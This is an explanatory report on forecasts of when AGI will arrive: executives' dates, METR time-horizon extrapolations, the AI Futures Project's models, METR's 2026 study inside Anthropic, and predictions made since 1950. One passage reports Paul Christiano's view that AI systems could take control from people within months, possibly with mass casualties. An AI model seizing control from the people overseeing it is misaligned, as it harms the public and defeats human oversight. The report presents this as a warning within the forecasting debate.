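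Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote in mid-2026 that AGI would not arrive this decade and was "not even close". He gave the same reasons as Hassabis did at Davos, that today's systems do not invent new theories or artistic genres and that robots are far behind human athletes.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI, all cognitive abilities | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
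| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI, cognitive and physical abilities | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, human-level cognition | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | About 65% | Before 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | "By 2026 or 2027" | 2026 to 2027 |
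| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses in a data centre | Perhaps 1 to 3 years; 90% within 10 | 2027 to 2029; by 2036 |
| Altman | Early 2025 | AGI | "Probably" in Trump's term | By January 2029 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Within about a year | By the end of 2025 |
| Musk | Early 2026 | AGI | Within the year | By the end of 2026 |
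| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | "AGI 2027" | 2027 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade | About 2035 |
| Li | May 2024 | AGI | More than 10 years | After 2034 |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | AGI | Not this decade | 2030 or later |

### Claims that AGI is already here

In late 2025, Altman told Kantrowitz that AGI was a poorly defined term. He wished everyone could agree that it had "whooshed by" and turn to superintelligence. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis at Davos a few weeks later, Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

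More such claims followed in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model receives information and takes actions, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

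Marcus also disputed the claim, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September. Legg called such declarations premature. Even a perfect score would only show that a machine can do one more thing that people can do. On Legg's test, people would then have to look for something else the machine cannot do, and such tasks are still easy to find. Tom's Guide notes that AI systems still lose track of information in long tasks and make basic logical mistakes.

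Hassabis has proposed a test that would be much harder to pass. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before one of Albert Einstein's discoveries, then see whether it makes the discovery on its own. According to the Free Press Journal, the training data would stop in 1911 and the system would have to derive general relativity, while Exame reports that the data would stop in 1901 and the system would have to reach Einstein's results of 1905.

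The impressive mathematical results of autumn 2026 would not meet this standard. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. At Davos, Hassabis had already distinguished solving a conjecture from coming up with an important one, which he considers much harder.

### Do company heads talk the dates down to raise money?

Intelligibberish argues that these forecasts are marketing, because each one generates headlines and brings in investment, and nobody is held to account when it fails. Hassabis came close to agreeing at Stanford, where he said that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there might be ulterior motives behind some of their messages, such as raising money.

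In January 2026, Amodei and Musk, whose companies relied on outside investors, expected AGI or powerful AI within about two years, while Hassabis, whose lab Alphabet funds, said five to ten. That difference fits the idea that money is the main explanation for the dates leaders give. But by October Hassabis had moved to 2028 or 2029, which removed most of the difference, even though Alphabet had not become short of money. Hassabis also has a fundraising interest through the drug-discovery company he runs, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May, but this seems unlikely to explain the change.

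Some people with no AI model to sell also give early dates. Lee reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder. This is an easier milestone than AGI, but Kokotajlo's dates are closer to the company heads' than to those of LEAP's experts. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is building an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if investors believe those models are a dead end.

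Company heads can also defend their dates by pointing out that they see models before anyone else does. This advantage is real but probably small. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the public can use nearly everything the leading labs have after "just a few months". A few months of extra knowledge could justify a somewhat earlier date, especially when progress is fast, but it could hardly explain a twenty-year difference from LEAP's experts. Company heads also know their own research plans and how much computing power they have ordered, which may help them forecast more than seeing the next model early does.

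Their calls to slow down complicate the accusation. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Asking for limits on your own product wouldn't normally attract investors, but warning that it is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Alberto reports that some people read the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public.

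The companies' concessions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI followed. Both gave up something real, because outsiders can now report what they find. The wider slowdown depends on other companies and governments, so a company that supports it gives up little unless they agree, and Trump rejected it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

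Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast to two to three years about a month after he backed calls for a slowdown. It is unclear from accounts of the interview whether his forecast assumes a slowdown. If it assumes none and one happens, AGI arriving later than he forecast wouldn't necessarily mean he misjudged the technology.

Company heads can have reasons besides money to sound urgent. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen provocative terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", partly so that governments, economists and the public would prepare. He did not say that he had chosen an earlier date for effect. But someone who wants governments to act has a reason to stress the early end of his range of dates, just as someone looking for investors does, so an outsider cannot tell from the date alone which motive he has.

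A company head can also be sincere and still be a poor guide to what experts think. People who expect AGI in fifty years don't usually start companies to build it, and investors don't usually give them billions of dollars if they do, so the heads of the leading companies tend to be people who expect AGI early. That bias probably stays much the same from year to year, so a change in one person's forecast is more informative than the forecast itself. On this view, the strongest evidence from the company heads is that Hassabis moved his date later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, although he didn't use the same definition each time, which weakens the evidence.

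## How are dates derived from measured trends?

A forecaster can get a date by extending a trend. She chooses a measure that rises as AI improves, works out how fast it has grown, decides what level would count as reaching the milestone, and finds the year when the trend reaches that level. The method's main attraction is that anyone can check the arithmetic. But the choices of measure and level are judgements, and either can move the date by years.

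Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central guess was that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. At that rate, a thirty-year-old has used about 10^24 calculations over about a billion seconds to learn what she knows. Cotra treated this as a low estimate for training such a system. Her high estimate, about 10^41, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, projected how quickly computing would become cheaper and budgets larger, and put the chance of a transformative system by about 2050 at 50%. In 2022 she moved that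 date to about 2040. Her low and high estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, so the date depended heavily on how she weighted the estimates in between.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most recent forecasts based on measured trends start from what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon, first published in March 2025, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary tests are a poor basis for a long trend because AI systems soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder tests that follow are not comparable with earlier ones. METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks and using human working time as the common scale. The tasks range from steps that take a software developer a few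 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

METR times skilled people on each task, then gives the same tasks to AI models and records how often they succeed. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which its success rate is 50%, called its horizon. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that the first study covered 170 tasks and 13 models. GPT-2, from 2019, could not do any task that took people more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months between the two models.

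A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model takes. It doesn't mean that the model can work by itself for 12 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

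Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the time humans take to complete a task as a measure of its difficulty. In one task, the programmer has to match payments made in different currencies and time zones, which takes experts almost 24 hours on average. Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" takes a child a few seconds, but language models were notorious for getting it wrong. Human working time is therefore a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail. It can still be useful for tracking progress on one kind of work, such as the software, security and machine-learning problems that make up nearly all of METR's tasks. A forecaster who uses the trend to predict when AGI will arrive has to assume that progress on other intellectual work follows a similar path.

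### From twelve hours to a working year

In February 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Suppose that a system counts as AGI, or close to it, when its horizon reaches a working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to become 167 times longer, and since 2^7.4 is about 167, it has to double about 7.4 times:

date = February 2026 + 7.4 × (time per doubling)

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Its January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. In April, the AI Futures Project used 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 months for Eli Lifland's. The table shows the date for each doubling time and for two other target lengths.

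| Target length | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 9.7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

In March 2025, METR expected the horizon to reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. The dates in the table are earlier mainly because the horizon grew faster than the old trend.

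There is no strong reason to choose 2,000 hours. A year is a natural length for a large project, but few employees spend a year on one well-defined task that can be marked as a success or failure. They do a series of shorter tasks, and part of the difficulty is deciding what to do next. Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much the choice of horizon matters. In April he reduced the horizon he required for the Automated Coder (AC), at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that alone moves the date about six months earlier. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the date later, by about 3.4 doublings, or 14 months, based on the gap between Opus 4.5's horizons at those two success rates.

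A year-long task is also far longer than METR can reliably measure. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR has few long tasks because they are expensive to build and check. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on a handful of results. The 2,000-hour target is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so a forecaster has to assume that the trend continues for another seven doublings that nobody can yet observe.

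The trend may not be a steady exponential either. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect it to speed up, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in late 2027, not mid-2028. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. Small disagreements about the shape of the curve can therefore lead to very different dates.

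Past data can help choose between curve shapes, up to a point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But a new technique can raise the rate of progress once without making it keep rising.

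### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project has tried to make its forecasts less dependent on the time horizon. Its computer model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI itself contribute to AI progress, which is measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The forecaster must enter how much effective compute an AC would need, and can estimate this from any of three measures, which the group calls anchors.

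The first anchor is METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it has "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at an AI company work with AI than without it. The third is AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it is loosely linked to AI's ability to replace programmers.

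Lifland and his co-authors prefer coding uplift, and they give a simple way to extrapolate it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives an AC in May 2028.

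The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's employees put the uplift at 4 on average in an April survey, but METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study published in February. METR considers its result too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives an AC in autumn 2027, and 1.2 gives one in May 2029.

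His doubling time also comes partly from the employee surveys. If employees exaggerated the benefit by the same proportion in the earlier and later estimates, the doubling time is unaffected. But if enthusiasm for AI has been growing inside the company, the exaggeration may have grown too, and the true doubling time would be longer than his estimate. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get realistic answers to such questions.

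The group combined the three anchors, with each author choosing their own weights. The table gives the year by which each author thought there was a 50% chance of an AC.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Brendan Halstead, the third author, forecast January 2029. Lifland was much less certain than Kokotajlo. He gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance by April 2030. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible.

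The three anchors gave surprisingly similar dates, which the paper calls "somewhat encouraging". This agreement is only mild support for the dates, because the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors and the same simulation converts each anchor into a date.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models.

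METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence is mainly a series of test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single number, and Anthropic keeps its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

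When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its rivals do, in which case its scores are the better guide.

METR also guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. These views don't necessarily conflict, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without growing its main training runs faster.

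Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further caveats from METR. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. METR also warned that it could be underestimating progress, since automating more research tasks could speed it up further. It saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident.

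Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The published scores are enough to support the claim that progress has sped up, but readers mostly have to trust METR's claim that AI is the main cause.

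The published scores can also fit a trend with less continuing acceleration. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with only the released models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to the old rate. METR's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. If so, some of the apparent continuing acceleration would be a one-off gain from a larger family of models.

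### How a faster pace became a 2027 date

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (One way to reach 1.7 is to take 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate and add it to 1.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

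The authors now all think the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a system that can do all of AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do virtually all intellectual work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the authors want companies and governments to slow it.

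They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
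| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so the agreement among the listed dates is weaker than it looks. Most rely on data from Anthropic, either the test scores or what its employees say. If METR's figure of 1.7 is too high, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

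The last method deserves particular caution. The authors ran their model many times with different assumptions, then discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. Few runs matched, and most of those already had very capable AI researchers, so they reached an SAR within months. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. An estimate that so few runs match can mean that the simulated world was too slow or that the estimate is wrong, but filtering assumes that the estimate is right. If the authors had used the 1.4 that METR got from all developers, and kept the 80% share for AI, the speed-up would have been about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so he would have had little reason to change his mind. The authors say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would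 overturn the main conclusions.

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why a doubling of the overall pace would be such a large change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through more computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple formula she uses, progress on algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

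rate of progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

A company needs four times the labour to go twice as fast with the same computing power, and nine times the labour to go three times as fast. After several months at the faster pace, the easier discoveries have been made, so Cotra raises her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

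Anthropic employees gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls, but METR called the polls very weak evidence. Cotra says her own estimate could easily be far too high or too low.

The most alarming dates come from her next step. If AI already speeds up the work this much, it will produce better AI sooner, which will speed up the work further. A simple extrapolation of that loop reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Progress may be slower than that, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last and experiments still take time. METR's analysis of such bottlenecks would help most in judging whether the extrapolation is reasonable, but Anthropic redacted it.

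### What AI does in everyday research

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are extending the wrong trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares test-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI completes tasks their staff give it. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. Horizons estimated from test scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

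Part of the gap comes from how METR measures. Its times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, as METR and the AI Futures Project already recognised. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to test designers choosing tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work has vague goals and unexpected complications.

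The gap alone would delay a forecast by only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam makes this point himself, but his more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the real horizon will fall further behind every month, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it. But four months is a short period for measuring growth, and companies may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the success rate.

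The November forecasts depend more on how fast Anthropic's models are improving than on time horizons. AI can speed up research even when it often fails. Suppose an agent fails at a third of the tasks that take a researcher an hour, and she needs five minutes to check each result. If she redoes the failures herself, she spends 25 minutes per task on average instead of 60, so she works 2.4 times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, so AI could be speeding up their work even though OpenAI's and Google's models have short horizons.

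Naam's data are a bigger problem for the prediction that an SAR will arrive in 2027. An SAR has to do research without a person checking and repairing its work, and the figures from everyday use suggest that AI is a long way from that. The capabilities index does little to counter his argument, because it too consists of tasks that are easy to mark. Anthropic could test his argument by publishing the same kind of data as OpenAI, but has not done so.

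### Forecasts after the METR study

thezvi accepts that progress has accelerated but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks that people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing about their own research.

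Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks that month and was interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel. He said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself rather than OpenAI, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. He wants companies to pause until safety and security are much better.

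Christiano was forecasting a danger, not a date for AGI. A disaster on that scale would require very capable AI, but not necessarily AI that could do most human work. A reader could also take "a reasonable chance" to mean 5% or 30%, and someone who gave either number could still consider 2030 a more likely date for AGI than 2027.

Mother Jones reports that even among people who worry about such disasters, most expect the greatest risks in a few years rather than a few months. The people who predict the earliest dates influence one another. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for comments on her article. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, especially since METR's study is the main reason several of them changed their minds.

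## How have predictions of human-level AI fared since 1950?

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was wrong, unless one accepts the recent claims that AGI is here. Sceptics often cite this record to dismiss current forecasts, but some famous predictions were more modest than people remember, and at least half the dates in the best-known collection are still in the future.

### Predictions whose dates have passed

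In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, the original Turing test. He expected that in about fifty years computers would "play the imitation game so well" that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This standard is far short of AGI, because the machine had to fool people only three times in ten, while random guessers would be wrong five times in ten.

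Turing thought a computer would need to store about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, to play the imitation game well. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he knew. By 2000 home computers could store far more, but nobody had written a program that played well enough. Large language models have since done so in five-minute tests, about 25 years later than he predicted.

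Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the much bolder prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

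Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs. Simon was explaining which jobs people would keep, so these exceptions don't weaken his claim about what machines would be technically able to do.

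Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" by then. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction had failed by 1997.

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported a more extreme prediction. It quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers reportedly found this a little optimistic and suggested fifteen.

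Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with a colleague that AI would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of this is from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, although his 1967 prediction did fail.

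The mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his predicted date. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that could take over the hardest problems in science, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimates were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, although the milestone changed a little each time.

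Most of his contemporaries were more cautious. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. More than 50 years have now passed, so only the last group could still be right.

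AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the median answer in Michie's poll as fifty years, or 2022. The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years might have chosen 50. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie's article gives little detail about how the poll worked, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself.

After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might arrive in the next few decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. A later search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers have therefore not been promising it continuously since the 1950s.

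### Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of those three predictions. He estimated the computing power of a human brain and when computers would match it. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to do so before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers passed his estimate before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Like Turing, he predicted hardware more accurately than what people would be able to do with it.

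Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Whether he is right depends on the version of the test. Some language models would already pass one with five minutes of casual questions, but the two-hour version that Metaculus uses is much harder.

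In 2011, Shane Legg was already predicting human-level AI in about 2028, then 17 years away. Unlike Good, neither Legg nor Kurzweil has pushed his date back as it approached, though Legg may have made his target easier by switching to minimal AGI.

| Who and when | Prediction | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A machine fools questioners three times in ten after five minutes | About 2000 | Failed, but machines did it later |
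| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | By about 1997 | Failed |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | Average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed, but he denied saying it |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Adult human-level intelligence | Median 2022 | Median failed; 42% gave later dates |
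| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million computer matches the brain's computing power | Before 2010 | Correct on his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | First date failed, second open |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AGI | About 2028 | Open |

### Is AI always twenty years away?

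Armstrong and Sotala tested this old joke against 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They took these from 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

People had worded their predictions in different ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year itself if someone gave it a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. This involved some guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be converted to dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant roughly the same thing.

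The resulting dates often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were in that range, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). Some suspect that researchers choose dates about twenty years away because these make their work sound important but are too distant to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala consider the clustering of expert predictions weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

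Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, had named this idea the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that date. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and how many years away they thought AI was. If the law were true, older people would tend to predict much shorter waits.

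Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. This turned out to be a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, where "expert authority" could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by the kind of work each person did:

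| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ considerably. People who work on AGI are twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a date 10 to 25 years away. This may be because they know more about AGI, or because optimists are more likely to choose to work on it. Armstrong still saw a preference for this range in every group except "others", though he warned that the data were very sparse.

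AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results, some entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It then added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median date stayed at 2030, while the mean, which a few extreme answers strongly influence, moved from 2040 to 2046.

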